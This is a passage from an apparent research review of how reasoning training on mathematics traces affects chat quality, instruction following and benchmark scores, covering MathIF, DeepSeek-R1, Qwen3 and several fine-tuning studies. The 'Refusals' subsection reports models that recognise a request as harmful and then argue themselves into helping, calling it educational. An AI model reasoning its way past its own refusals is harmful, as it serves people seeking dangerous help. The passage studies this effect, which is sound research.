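Zhao and colleagues also found that traces were usually longer on prompts where the reasoning model did worse than the chat model. On MT-Bench, QwQ-32B's traces averaged about 2,190 tokens on those prompts and 1,290 on prompts where it did better. The pattern was reversed for the two OpenThinker models on IFEval. Hard prompts probably lead to both longer traces and worse responses, so the correlation doesn't show that long traces cause bad responses.

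### Constraints on mathematics problems

The IFEval losses might arise because reasoning models learn from mathematics and then face requests of another kind. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, tested this with a benchmark called MathIF, which attaches constraints to mathematics problems. Its 420 prompts draw on five sources, from primary-school word problems to AIME. Each has one, two or three constraints that a program can check, such as writing fewer than 500 words, avoiding commas or ending with a set phrase. If $c_i$ is 1 when a response meets constraint $i$ and 0 when it does not, the two scores for a prompt with $n$ constraints are

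$$\text{hard} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} c_i, \qquad \text{soft} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i.$$

A response that meets two of three constraints gets 0 on the hard score and 0.67 on the soft one. Even on a familiar subject, the best of 23 models, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint on only 50.7 percent of prompts.

Across the 23 released models that Fu and colleagues compared, the share of problems solved without constraints and the hard score have a correlation of about 0.77, so models that were better at mathematics also tended to follow instructions better. This runs against the trade-off the paper describes, in which better reasoners are harder to control. As with the correlation between mathematics and chat scores, the cause may simply be that some developers do everything well. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, for example, rank near the top on both measures.

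The argument for a trade-off rests on the training experiments. Fu and colleagues collected 18,000 correct solutions, with traces, from QwQ-32B and used them for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of four Qwen base models. They also applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to the same models, either after SFT or directly from the base. For Qwen2.5-7B, SFT raised average accuracy on mathematics from 13.6 to 23.1 percent and lowered the hard score from 16.0 to 7.9. Direct reinforcement learning raised accuracy further, to 28.4, and lowered the hard score less, to 10.5. With a small added reward for using the markers around the trace, accuracy reached 24.8 and the hard score fell only to 14.5.

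The other three base models started at 10 percent or below and lost at most about 2 points. With 420 prompts, a score near 10 percent has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so only the result for Qwen2.5-7B is clear. None of the four models had been instruction-tuned, so the experiments can't show how much an instruction-tuned model's ability to follow instructions would decline.

Two released models trained from the same base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, suggest that the mix of training data affects instruction following. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which does not separate its reasoning from its answer, has a hard score of 9.1, while DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has 26.4. When Fu and colleagues trained the same base on their 18,000 mathematics solutions, the score fell slightly, from 9.8 to 8.1. DeepSeek's dataset was far larger and also contained general requests, so reasoning SFT can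 improve instruction following if the data includes more than mathematics, or perhaps if there is much more of it.

Longer reasoning traces also seem to make models worse at following instructions. Fu and colleagues continued reinforcement learning on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with different limits on response length. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the model's hard score was 19.1 and its mathematics accuracy was 28.7 percent; with a limit of 8,000, the hard score was 14.3 and accuracy was 39.8 percent. The researchers suspect that a long trace puts the answer too far from the instruction. To test this, they repeated the constraint at the end of the trace. Qwen3-32B's hard score rose from 43.8 to 59.3, while the share of problems it solved fell from 70.0 to 63.8 percent. The model could evidently follow many of the constraints it had been breaking, which suggests that at least part of the loss comes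 from the trace and does not require a lasting change in the weights.

### The stages of DeepSeek-R1

The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, published in *Nature* in 2025, is the most useful record of how chat scores change during training. It gives scores for three intermediate checkpoints and for R1-Zero, a separate model that DeepSeek trained without SFT.

| Checkpoint | Training that produced it | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | IFEval |
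|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Verifiable rewards, from the base model | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 | 46.6 |
| Dev1 | SFT on thousands of conversational traces | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 | 71.7 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning, from Dev1 | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 | 72.0 |
| Dev3 | SFT on reasoning and general examples | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 | 78.1 |
| R1 | Mixed reinforcement learning, from Dev3 | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 | 83.3 |

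R1-Zero is strong at reasoning but weak at general chat. It scored within 2 points of the final model on AIME but won only 24.7 percent of its AlpacaEval comparisons. Some of the AlpacaEval deficit is due to presentation, since R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Dev1, which was trained on a few thousand traces in a conversational style, scored twice as high as R1-Zero on AlpacaEval but 19 points lower on AIME.

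The step from Dev1 to Dev2 is the table's closest test of transfer, because DeepSeek aimed that round of training at reasoning. Scores rose by 15 points on AIME and 5.7 on AlpacaEval, but fell by 3.8 on Arena-Hard. DeepSeek concluded that this training had a "limited influence on user preference-oriented benchmarks". Dev2 scored 73.2 on Arena-Hard, well below the 85.5 of DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary assistant from the same base model. These two scores come from different reports but are probably comparable, because both reports give R1 a score of 92.3.

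In the last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training, from the Dev3 checkpoint to the final model, the chat benchmarks AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard rose by 25.5 and 16.7 points, while the math benchmark AIME rose by only 1.7. DeepSeek added general prompts and rewards for helpfulness and safety in this stage.

The gain on Arena-Hard probably overstates the improvement users would notice. To train the helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek collected 66,000 pairs of responses and had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair four times, using Arena-Hard's prompt format. R1 was therefore trained to produce responses that score well under nearly the same instructions that the benchmark gives its judge. DeepSeek kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length across the dataset to limit length bias. R1's score rose even more on AlpacaEval, which uses a different template. This suggests that the gains don't come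 only from fitting Arena-Hard's instructions, although AlpacaEval also uses a language model as the judge.

The gain also cannot be credited to the preference rewards alone. DeepSeek used them only near the end of the last stage, and it sampled responses at a lower temperature throughout that stage, which made the responses less random. The step to Dev3 is even harder to interpret. DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it on about 800,000 examples, so Dev3 differs from Dev2 in its data, training method and amount of training.

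The earlier reasoning training may have made the preference rewards more effective, for example by giving the model a habit of planning that preference training could then adapt to chat. Consistent with this, R1 scored higher than DeepSeek-V3, which had its own preference training, by 7 points on Arena-Hard and 11.5 in creative writing. Testing this explanation would require applying R1's last training stage to a model without the reasoning training, and the paper reports no such run.

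### The last three stages of Qwen3

Alibaba trained its larger Qwen3 models in a similar order. It started with SFT on long reasoning traces in mathematics, code, logic and science, then used reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. In the third stage, it trained on a mix of the model's own traces and ordinary responses to requests such as creative writing and role-play, so that one model could answer with or without thinking. The fourth stage was reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, with rewards from rules, a reward model and comparison with reference answers. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives scores for the 32-billion-parameter model after each of the last three stages.

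| Benchmark | After reasoning RL | After adding the non-thinking mode | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, thinking | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, thinking | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| Arena-Hard, thinking | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| IFEval, thinking | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| AIME 2024, non-thinking | – | 28.5 | 31.0 |
| Arena-Hard, non-thinking | – | 88.5 | 92.8 |

As at DeepSeek, the general training stages raised the chat scores. Arena-Hard rose by 7 points and IFEval by 12, while AIME and LiveCodeBench each fell by 2 to 3. Alibaba suspects that the broader training diluted the model's specialised skill, and says it accepted the loss in exchange for versatility.

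In the table, the model already scored 86.8 on Arena-Hard before Alibaba gave it any general instruction data, and the company had removed requests for general text from the first stage. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a finished assistant of the same size, scored 74.5. The table has no scores from before the reinforcement learning on reasoning, so it can't show whether that stage helped or hurt chat.

This may partly reflect transfer, but there are other explanations. Qwen3 has a better base model than Qwen2.5, and good programming raises Arena-Hard scores. QwQ-32B, which scored 89.5 on Arena-Hard, also wrote candidate responses for the first stage, so Qwen3 could have copied some of QwQ-32B's conversational manner from its solutions to mathematics problems. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had no such teacher and scored 53.6.

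In the finished Qwen3-32B, the thinking trace itself adds little to these chat scores. Turning thinking on raises the model's AIME score from 31.0 to 81.4 but its Arena-Hard score only from 92.8 to 93.8. Smaller models' chat scores gain more from thinking. The 8-billion-parameter version rises from 79.6 to 85.8 on Arena-Hard and from 64.5 to 75.0 in creative writing.

The LLM judge gave the largest version, Qwen3-235B, a higher creative writing score with thinking (84.6) than without (80.4), and its Arena-Hard scores were almost equal (95.6 with thinking and 96.1 without). But Arena's human voters preferred the model without thinking.

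## Controlled experiments: fine-tuning on reasoning data and measuring chat

When released models differ in chat quality, the difference can have many causes, and controlled training experiments can rule out most of them. Much of this work tests the claim that "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", which comes from a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues that used synthetic tasks. On this view, a model trained to imitate worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) improves only on similar problems, while a model rewarded for correct answers (reinforcement learning, or RL) also improves on other kinds. If the same were true of chat, a developer could preserve chat quality just by using RL instead of SFT.

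### An audit of released models

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested whether gains in mathematics carry over to other tasks. They first compared more than 20 open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 12 benchmarks. Four cover mathematics, four cover other reasoning such as code and science, and four are tests they call "non-reasoning". The last four are IFEval, CoQA (short conversational questions about a passage), MC-TACO (common sense about time, such as how long an event usually lasts) and HaluEval (detecting made-up information in a text).

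None of the four benchmarks measures chat quality. CoQA has a conversational format, but its answers are short facts taken from the passage. A model could do well on all four and still give cold or useless advice, so the audit is only indirect evidence about chat quality.

To compare models with different starting points, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index. They average the relative change in score over a group of benchmarks, then divide the result by the same average for mathematics:

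$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{a_i}{s_i}-1\right),\qquad \text{index} = 100\times\frac{G_{\text{non-reasoning}}}{G_{\text{mathematics}}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of benchmarks in the group, and $s_i$ and $a_i$ are the scores on benchmark $i$ before and after training. An index of 50 means the relative gain on non-reasoning tests was half that in mathematics. A negative index means the non-reasoning scores fell.

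All nine SFT models in the comparison had a negative index on non-reasoning tests, from −3 to −166, while five of the six reinforcement-learning models had a positive one. This is weaker support for the slogan than it appears, because the audit can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the starting point. Seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned assistants, while all six reinforcement-learning models started from base models. Assistants have more room to decline because they start with higher scores. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, scores 80.0 on IFEval before any reasoning training, compared with 47.4 for its base version.

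### The same problems, taught two ways

Huan and colleagues then trained three models of their own from Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They used SFT to train one on solutions that Qwen3-32B generated with long reasoning traces, and another on solutions it generated with its thinking mode switched off. They trained the third with GRPO on the same problems, rewarding correct final answers and providing no example solutions.

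| | Base model | SFT with traces | SFT without traces | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |
| Mean relative change, mathematics | – | +157% | +18% | +176% |
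| Mean relative change, non-reasoning | – | −65% | −45% | +52% |
| Transferability Index, non-reasoning | – | −41 | −250 | +29 |

Reinforcement learning and SFT with traces produced similar gains in mathematics, but only SFT came with a large loss on IFEval. The comparison is fairer than the audit because all three models share a starting point and received roughly 140 updates each.

The SFT and reinforcement learning recipes differed in more than their training signal. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was 50 times higher for SFT. Developers commonly use low rates for reinforcement learning, and the smaller updates were evidently enough to teach the mathematics. SFT with a lower learning rate might have done less damage, or it might have done more damage by leaving the model half-trained.

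The index makes the two SFT models hard to compare because it divides by the mathematics gain, which was small for the model trained without traces. That model lost less outside reasoning, with its average on the four non-reasoning scores falling from 45.7 to 29.0, compared with 21.1 for the model trained with traces. Yet its index is −250 (a relative loss of 45 percent divided by a mathematics gain of 18 percent), about six times the −41 of the model with traces (65 percent divided by 157 percent). The small divisor also gives the model without traces the highest index of the three on other reasoning tests, at +742.

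Relative changes also exaggerate small improvements when the starting score is low. CoQA accounts for 88 percent of the reinforcement-learning model's non-reasoning gain because the model's score there rose from 10.0 to 28.2. Without CoQA, the index would fall from 29 to about 5. The 0.8-point rise on IFEval is too small to be meaningful.

The audit has these problems too. Its highest non-reasoning index, +105, is for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning. That model gained one percentage point each on CoQA (0.3 to 1.3) and HaluEval (1.1 to 2.1) and got slightly worse on the other two tests. DAPO-Qwen-32B, also trained by reinforcement learning, fell from 83.8 to 59.8 on IFEval and from 52.1 to 25.5 on HaluEval, but its index is only −7 because its mathematics scores rose so much. For the reinforcement-learning version of General-Reasoner, Huan and colleagues report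 an index of +39, but the scores in their appendix give about −6.

The pattern is less clear in the raw scores than in the index. Reinforcement learning on mathematics usually did little harm to IFEval scores, but DAPO-Qwen-32B lost almost as many points as the SFT models that Huan and colleagues trained.

### Lost ability or unreadable output

HaluEval questions require a yes or no answer, so random guessing would score about 50 percent. The SFT model with traces scored 2.3 percent, much lower than a model that had forgotten everything would score if it still answered yes or no.

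Suppose the scoring program can read a share $f$ of the answers, and readable answers are right with probability $q$. The score is then $f \times q$. If $q$ is at least 0.5, a score of 2.3 percent means that $f$ is at most 4.6 percent, so more than 95 percent of the answers were probably unreadable, perhaps because they contained a long trace instead of a single word. Even the base model, at 35.7 percent, must have given many unreadable answers. The rise to 40.7 percent after reinforcement learning could therefore come from more readable output alone.

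Alibaba's own Qwen3-14B supports this explanation. Huan and colleagues found that it scored 70.7 on HaluEval with its thinking mode off and 5.5 with it on. The weights are the same in both modes, so switching modes can't have erased any knowledge. On IFEval, the same model scored 90.5 without thinking and 42.9 with it, almost exactly the 42.3 of the SFT model with traces. Huan and colleagues describe no step that removes the trace before scoring. If the program checked the trace along with the response, the model would almost always fail a rule such as "use no commas".

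Some of the losses seem more likely to be real. On MC-TACO, Qwen3-14B with thinking scored 66.1 and the SFT model scored 38.2, so the presence of a trace doesn't explain that drop. On IFEval, the SFT model without traces also dropped to 41.4, though it had no long traces that could cause scoring errors.

Failures can also be worse than bad formatting. Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email and told the model to repeat the request first. The reinforcement-learning model did so and wrote the email. The SFT model discussed how to begin, repeated itself for more than 3,000 tokens, and never wrote it. Its trace planned a polite tone, a leaving date and an offer to help with the handover, so it had the material for a good email but failed to finish the task. A judge of chat quality would rightly fail this response, though further training might correct the problem.

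### Recovery after eight passes

Ren, Wang and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon (*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, 2026). They trained the same base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on 20,480 mathematics problems with correct solutions that included long reasoning traces from the same teacher, Qwen3-32B. They removed the traces from the trained model's responses before scoring them on IFEval and AlpacaEval.

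Their version of AlpacaEval scores each response with a reward model and averages the scores over the 805 prompts. It doesn't use an LLM judge or compare the responses with another model's. This is the only measure of open-ended chat in either study.

After one epoch (a single pass through the data), Ren and colleagues found a smaller version of the loss that Huan and colleagues had reported. IFEval fell from 64.2 to 54.3 and the AlpacaEval reward from 0.53 to 0.42, while AIME 2024 rose from 14.7 to 44.3. HaluEval also rose, from 54.7 to 76.0. Because both studies used the same base model and teacher, this HaluEval score is strong evidence that unreadable output caused the near-zero HaluEval scores in the earlier study.

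A learning rate five times lower made the loss worse, with IFEval at 40.5 and AlpacaEval at −0.84 after one epoch. This is evidence against the idea that SFT does harm by changing the weights too much. At this stage, the problem seemed to be too little training.

The researchers then trained for eight epochs, or 640 updates, and repeated the run with three random seeds. The table gives the averages.

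| Updates (epochs) | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval reward | Mean length on IFEval, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 64.2 | 0.53 | 3,700 |
| 20 (¼) | 24.3 | 35.6 | −1.94 | 28,300 |
| 40 (½) | 39.1 | 45.4 | −0.30 | 14,000 |
| 80 (1) | 48.3 | 58.2 | 0.53 | 8,900 |
| 160 (2) | 55.3 | 61.7 | 1.03 | 6,900 |
| 320 (4) | 61.3 | 65.9 | 1.32 | 4,200 |
| 640 (8) | 66.0 | 68.4 | 1.49 | 3,800 |

Chat quality collapsed within 20 updates, then recovered, and was clearly above its starting point by the second epoch. The IFEval score passed its starting point only around the fourth epoch. Mathematics improved long before either, so a test after half an epoch would have shown much better mathematics but worse chat than at the start.

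The problem seems to have been that responses were too long. After 20 updates, responses to IFEval prompts averaged 28,300 tokens, close to the limit of 32,768, so most probably never finished. Ren and colleagues argue that the model first learns the outward form of a long trace, such as writing "wait" and trying again, and only later learns when to check, change course or stop. On one geometry problem, the model after 40 updates repeatedly wrote that it was stuck and ran out of tokens. After 640 updates, it corrected its own arithmetic error.

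The recovery depends on the number of updates as well as the number of passes. In another run, the researchers went through the 20,480 examples once in smaller batches, making 640 updates instead of 80. The AlpacaEval score reached 0.93, compared with 0.42 for the original single pass. Going through only 2,560 of the examples eight times, again with 640 updates, did slightly better, at 1.10. The learning rate was the same, so the smaller batches also changed how noisy each update was.

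Training can also go on too long. When the learning rate was doubled and held constant for 16 epochs, the AlpacaEval score peaked at 1.39 but ended at −0.76, and mathematics scores also declined. Training for 16 epochs at the normal learning rate did not harm chat in this way.

Not every model recovered fully. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B-Base started at 55.2 on IFEval, fell to 26.5, and recovered only to 42.3 after eight epochs, though its AlpacaEval reward ended above its starting value. InternLM2.5-20B also finished a few points below its starting IFEval score. Chat quality recovered more consistently than the ability to follow precise instructions.

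All of these models started as base models, whose chat quality is easy to improve. Ren and colleagues chose base models to separate new abilities from the retention of old ones. But their results don't show whether a finished assistant would regain its chat quality after a dip, which a developer adding reasoning to an existing product would need to know.

### Good for mathematics, good for chat

To find out which part of the data helped, Ren and colleagues trained the same model on four datasets of about 20,000 examples each. The first was the long-trace set. For the second, they deleted the traces and kept the final step-by-step solutions. The third, NuminaMath, used the same problems with short, human-written solutions of mixed quality. The fourth replaced mathematics with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. Its solutions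 contain long traces of trial and error but no advanced mathematics.

| Training data, Qwen3-14B-Base | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 64.2 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics, long traces | 66.0 | 68.9 | 1.42 |
| Mathematics, same solutions without traces | 17.0 | 71.7 | 2.11 |
| Mathematics, NuminaMath solutions | 14.0 | 52.8 | −0.45 |
| Countdown, long traces | 41.7 | 61.3 | 1.36 |

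The best data for mathematics was not the best for chat. Removing the traces eliminated almost all of the AIME gain and raised the chat score by a further 0.69. Two other reward models ranked the datasets in the same order on AlpacaEval.

Better reasoning probably doesn't explain the improvement in chat, because the model trained without traces made the largest gain in chat while hardly improving at competition mathematics. It also improved quickly, reaching 1.97 after half an epoch. More likely, the examples taught it how an assistant writes. The solutions come from Qwen3-32B, a finished assistant, and are clear, organised and complete. A base model can pick up those habits from 20,000 mathematics solutions and apply them to questions on other subjects, such as gardening.

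The NuminaMath results are similar. Training on the human solutions made the model worse at chat than before, even though the problems were identical. Many of those solutions skip steps, and a model that learns to be terse and skip steps will probably give less satisfying answers to other questions too. The quality of the writing in the examples seems to have mattered more than the subject.

Results with Countdown, a number game, also give reason to doubt that mathematical knowledge helps chat. Training on Countdown with traces gave almost the same chat score as training on real mathematics with traces (1.36 against 1.42), although the two models differed by 24 points on AIME. At 8 billion parameters, real mathematics was clearly better for chat (0.92 against 0.13), but Countdown was slightly ahead at 4 billion and led by 1.4 at 1.7 billion.

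Ren and colleagues also fine-tuned on 20,480 programming problems, with traces written by QwQ-32B. The resulting model scored 1.76 on AlpacaEval and 73.7 on IFEval, both above the results for mathematics. The teacher had changed as well as the subject, so the gain can't be attributed to programming. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces for the mathematics problems instead, the AlpacaEval score was 1.09, so changing the teacher alone can make a difference of that size.

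### Larger models lose less from traces

The same two mathematics datasets gave different results across four sizes of Qwen3 base model. Each cell lists the score before training, then after SFT with traces, then after SFT without them.

| Parameters | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 5.7 / 5.0 / 5.7 | 35.0 / 33.7 / 40.6 | −4.99 / −2.53 / 0.36 |
| 4 billion | 11.0 / 30.7 / 11.7 | 49.2 / 47.7 / 55.9 | −2.21 / 0.05 / 1.43 |
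| 8 billion | 12.0 / 47.7 / 13.3 | 54.8 / 56.6 / 63.7 | −0.13 / 0.92 / 1.85 |
| 14 billion | 14.7 / 66.0 / 17.0 | 64.2 / 68.9 / 71.7 | 0.53 / 1.42 / 2.11 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that more capable models generalise better from reasoning data, and that the smallest model improved only marginally or got worse on every benchmark. This fairly describes most of their tests, but not chat. With traces, the smallest model gained 2.46 points on AlpacaEval and the largest gained 0.89. The smallest model started very low, so it had more room to improve. Still, it improved at chat without improving at mathematics, which is more evidence that the two gains have different causes.

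Model size has a clearer effect on the difference between the two kinds of training, which shrinks as models get larger. Compared with training on the same solutions without traces, training on long traces lowered reward by 2.89 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 1.38 at 4 billion, 0.93 at 8 billion and 0.69 at 14 billion. It is unknown whether the loss disappears or becomes a gain in much larger models, because the largest model in the study had 27 billion parameters and no control trained without traces.

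In one pair of responses about learning badminton, the 1.7-billion-parameter model restarted its explanation several times, drifted to other topics and borrowed scoring terms from tennis. The 14-billion-parameter model explained the aim, scoring and basic technique in order, with one small error. When Ren and colleagues compared how well the two models predicted 11 long training responses, the larger model had its biggest advantage on words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction. The smaller model seems to have learned to produce long text without learning how to control its direction.

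### Reinforcement learning on the same problems

Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO, using the same problems, batch size and number of updates as the SFT run. They tried two rewards. One gave credit for the correct format only when the answer was right, and the other gave it regardless.

| Training method | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 64.2 | 0.53 |
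| SFT with long traces | 66.0 | 68.9 | 1.42 |
| GRPO, format credit only if correct | 19.7 | 65.9 | 0.68 |
| GRPO, format credit always | 17.0 | 69.7 | 0.58 |

On this evidence, SFT was better for chat than reinforcement learning, which is the opposite of the slogan. Reinforcement learning made almost no difference to chat. The changes of 0.15 and 0.05 are no larger than the variation between seeds in some of the SFT checkpoints.

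But this model learned hardly any mathematics from GRPO, so there was little to carry over. Huan and colleagues reached 55.7 on AIME with the same method and base model in 140 updates. Ren and colleagues note that GRPO is sensitive to reward design and can collapse into repetitive answers, and they don't claim that SFT is generally better. SFT also has an advantage on chat here because its examples come from a polished assistant, while GRPO gives the model no examples to imitate.

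Each study thus tested one of the methods poorly. Huan and colleagues stopped SFT before the point at which IFEval scores recovered in Ren and colleagues' experiments, and Ren and colleagues used a version of reinforcement learning that barely worked. The best run of each method greatly improved mathematics scores without lowering IFEval scores.

### Refusals

Training on traces also weakened refusals, even though the data contained only mathematics. Ren and colleagues gave the 14-billion-parameter model 300 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 judge the responses. The model fully complied with 20 percent of the requests before training, 54 percent after SFT with traces, and 23 percent after SFT on the same solutions without traces. The traces, rather than the mathematics, therefore seem to be responsible for the weaker refusals.

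In many traces, the model identified a request as harmful and then gave a reason to help anyway, for example by calling the purpose educational. Ren and colleagues suggest that it had learned to look for a way around any obstacle, including its own tendency to refuse. They counted such passages by searching for fixed phrases, which can miscount. But the pattern agrees with the results of Zhao and colleagues, whose reasoning models usually refused more often with their traces switched off. Unlike the loss of chat quality, this side effect didn't fade with further training.

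### Paired responses from one teacher

Ren and colleagues made their control by cutting the traces out of finished solutions. In *When Does Reasoning Matter?* (2025), Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues instead had the teacher model, Qwen3-235B, answer every prompt twice, once with its thinking mode on and once with it off. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on the resulting pairs, 1.3 million on general prompts and 300,000 on mathematics.

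A language model marked the answers, which should reduce the problem of unreadable output, since a judge can find a correct answer in a badly organised response. But it marked them only for correctness. The tests that Boizard and colleagues call general open-ended tasks are IFEval and two similar reading tests, CoQA and SQuAD. "Open-ended" here means that the model writes its answer instead of choosing from a list. Like the study by Huan and colleagues, this one does not measure whether people would like the responses.

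Reasoning traces helped a lot when models were trained on general prompts. In this group of tests, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with traces came close to or matched a 14-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary responses. When models were trained on mathematics alone, traces beat ordinary responses on these tests only at 14 billion parameters. On mathematics tasks, traces began to help at about 1.5 billion.

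Training on reasoning traces about general requests improved general answers even in quite small models, whereas training on traces about mathematics did so only in the largest. The datasets differed in more than subject, since the general one was more than four times as large and included some mathematics and code. But the 14-billion-parameter model matched the results of general training after training on only the smaller mathematics set, which suggests that larger models can more easily apply habits learned in one subject to another.

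Boizard and colleagues took models already trained to reason about general prompts and trained them further on mathematics. Models above 3 billion parameters kept their general abilities, but those below 1.5 billion showed signs of forgetting, and the 0.5-billion model got worse overall. Even where reasoning traces helped, they increased the compute needed to generate answers on open-ended tasks about sevenfold.

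### Where the studies disagree

Several of the apparent conflicts come from training length or scoring. Both Huan and colleagues and Ren and colleagues found that a short run of SFT on long traces lowers IFEval scores. At 14 billion parameters, Boizard and colleagues found traces better than ordinary responses, while Ren and colleagues found them slightly worse on IFEval. But two of the three tests Boizard and colleagues used measure whether a model reads a passage correctly, and checking one's work probably helps more with that than with style or format. In both studies, traces compared better with ordinary responses as models grew.

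The results for SFT without traces are harder to reconcile. Huan and colleagues saw IFEval fall from 69.2 to 41.4 after 1.5 epochs, while Ren and colleagues saw it rise from 64.2 to 65.8 after one epoch and to 71.7 after eight. Both studies used the same base model and solutions written by Qwen3-32B. Training length can't explain the difference, because Ren and colleagues found no loss after either one epoch or eight. Traces left in the output can't explain it either.

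The solutions themselves may have differed. In one study the teacher wrote them with thinking off, and in the other it wrote them after a trace that the researchers then deleted. Differences in scoring may also explain part of the disagreement, since the two models without traces scored 3.3 and about 70 on HaluEval, a gap far too wide to come from a difference in knowledge. Both groups have released their models, so scoring all of them with one program would show how much of the disagreement comes from scoring.

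The two groups also disagree about what causes the damage. The ICML 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* now identifies on-policy training, rather than reinforcement learning, as the key to transfer, whether the signal comes from rewards or supervised examples. Under this account, SFT does harm when the examples come from another model, but a model that learns from its own responses should keep its other abilities. Huan and colleagues support this account by measuring how much each kind of training changes a model internally.

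Ren and colleagues' data only partly fit the on-policy account. Long traces from another model caused a sharp early drop in chat quality, and GRPO, which is on-policy, did no harm. But the solutions without traces also came from another model, and they improved chat within half an epoch. Whether a teacher's examples help or hurt a base model's conversation evidently depends on what the teacher wrote. The on-policy account may be more accurate for a model that already converses well, because copying a teacher then replaces good habits instead of supplying missing ones. An experiment could test this by training a finished assistant on the same mathematics problems in separate runs, once with a teacher's solutions and once with its own correct ones, and scoring its chat after each.

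## Controlled experiments: amount of data, mixture and training loss

The models in the previous section learned mostly from reasoning problems. Developers of general assistants usually train on mathematics, code and conversations together, so they have to decide how much of each to use, in what order, and how much weight to give each token in the training loss. Task scores and chat scores often respond differently to these choices.

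### How scores grow with data

*How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned Meta's first LLaMA base models, with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters, on three datasets: 110,000 worked answers to 7,500 school word problems, 20,000 programming exercises, and 86,000 examples of users' conversations with ChatGPT and other chatbots. The researchers trained on each dataset alone, using all of it, a quarter, a 16th, a 64th or a 256th. They tested mathematics with GSM8K (a set of similar word problems), programming with HumanEval, and chat with MT-Bench.

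Mathematics performance improved steadily with more data at every model size. Chat performance improved sharply between 336 and 1,344 conversations, then slowly up to the full 86,000. Programming performance was erratic in the two smaller models, but in the largest it grew roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data.

The researchers also compared several ways of combining the three full datasets. Each cell lists results for the 7-, 13- and 33-billion-parameter models, in that order.

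| Training data | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations only | 11.1 / 14.0 / 26.1 | 5.88 / 6.13 / 6.63 |
| Mathematics only | 49.1 / 51.4 / 57.9 | 2.53 / 2.54 / 3.18 |
| Code only | 4.5 / 5.2 / 6.1 | 4.30 / 3.53 / 4.18 |
| All three mixed | 47.5 / 50.9 / 56.7 | 5.76 / 5.73 / 6.07 |
| Code, then mathematics, then conversations | 31.4 / 39.1 / 47.3 | 5.72 / 5.93 / 6.73 |
| Code and mathematics mixed, then conversations | 32.6 / 40.5 / 44.2 | 6.02 / 5.93 / 6.43 |
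| As above, with a little code and mathematics kept in the last stage | 41.9 / 46.5 / 56.4 | 6.08 / 6.03 / 6.73 |

The models trained only on mathematics were the best at word problems and by far the worst at chat. Without MT-Bench scores for the base models, it is unclear whether this training made their chat worse or just failed to improve it. The code-only models were better at chat, although much worse at mathematics. Their training examples were at least phrased as instructions to an assistant, whereas every mathematics example was a word problem followed by a calculation. Ren and colleagues later improved a base model's chat by training it on mathematics alone, but the solutions in their data were written by a model already trained as an assistant.

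### The claim that a thousand examples suffice

The early plateau in chat fits a claim from *LIMA* (Zhou and colleagues, 2023) that a strong base model needs only about 1,000 well-chosen examples to become a good assistant. Some of LIMA's examples came from sites such as Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and people wrote others for the dataset. Dong and colleagues took their result as support for the claim. Their 1,344 conversations were simply a fraction of a larger collection, so most of the early gain in chat did not require careful selection.

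Later results are less favourable to LIMA. Chatterjee and colleagues trained five base models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on LIMA's 1,000 examples, 52,000 from Alpaca-Cleaned, and 150,000 from Tülu 2, a mixture of many sources. With the standard loss, LIMA produced the lowest average score for all five models. Llama-3-8B, for example, averaged 45.5 with LIMA, 52.5 with Alpaca-Cleaned and 54.1 with Tülu 2.

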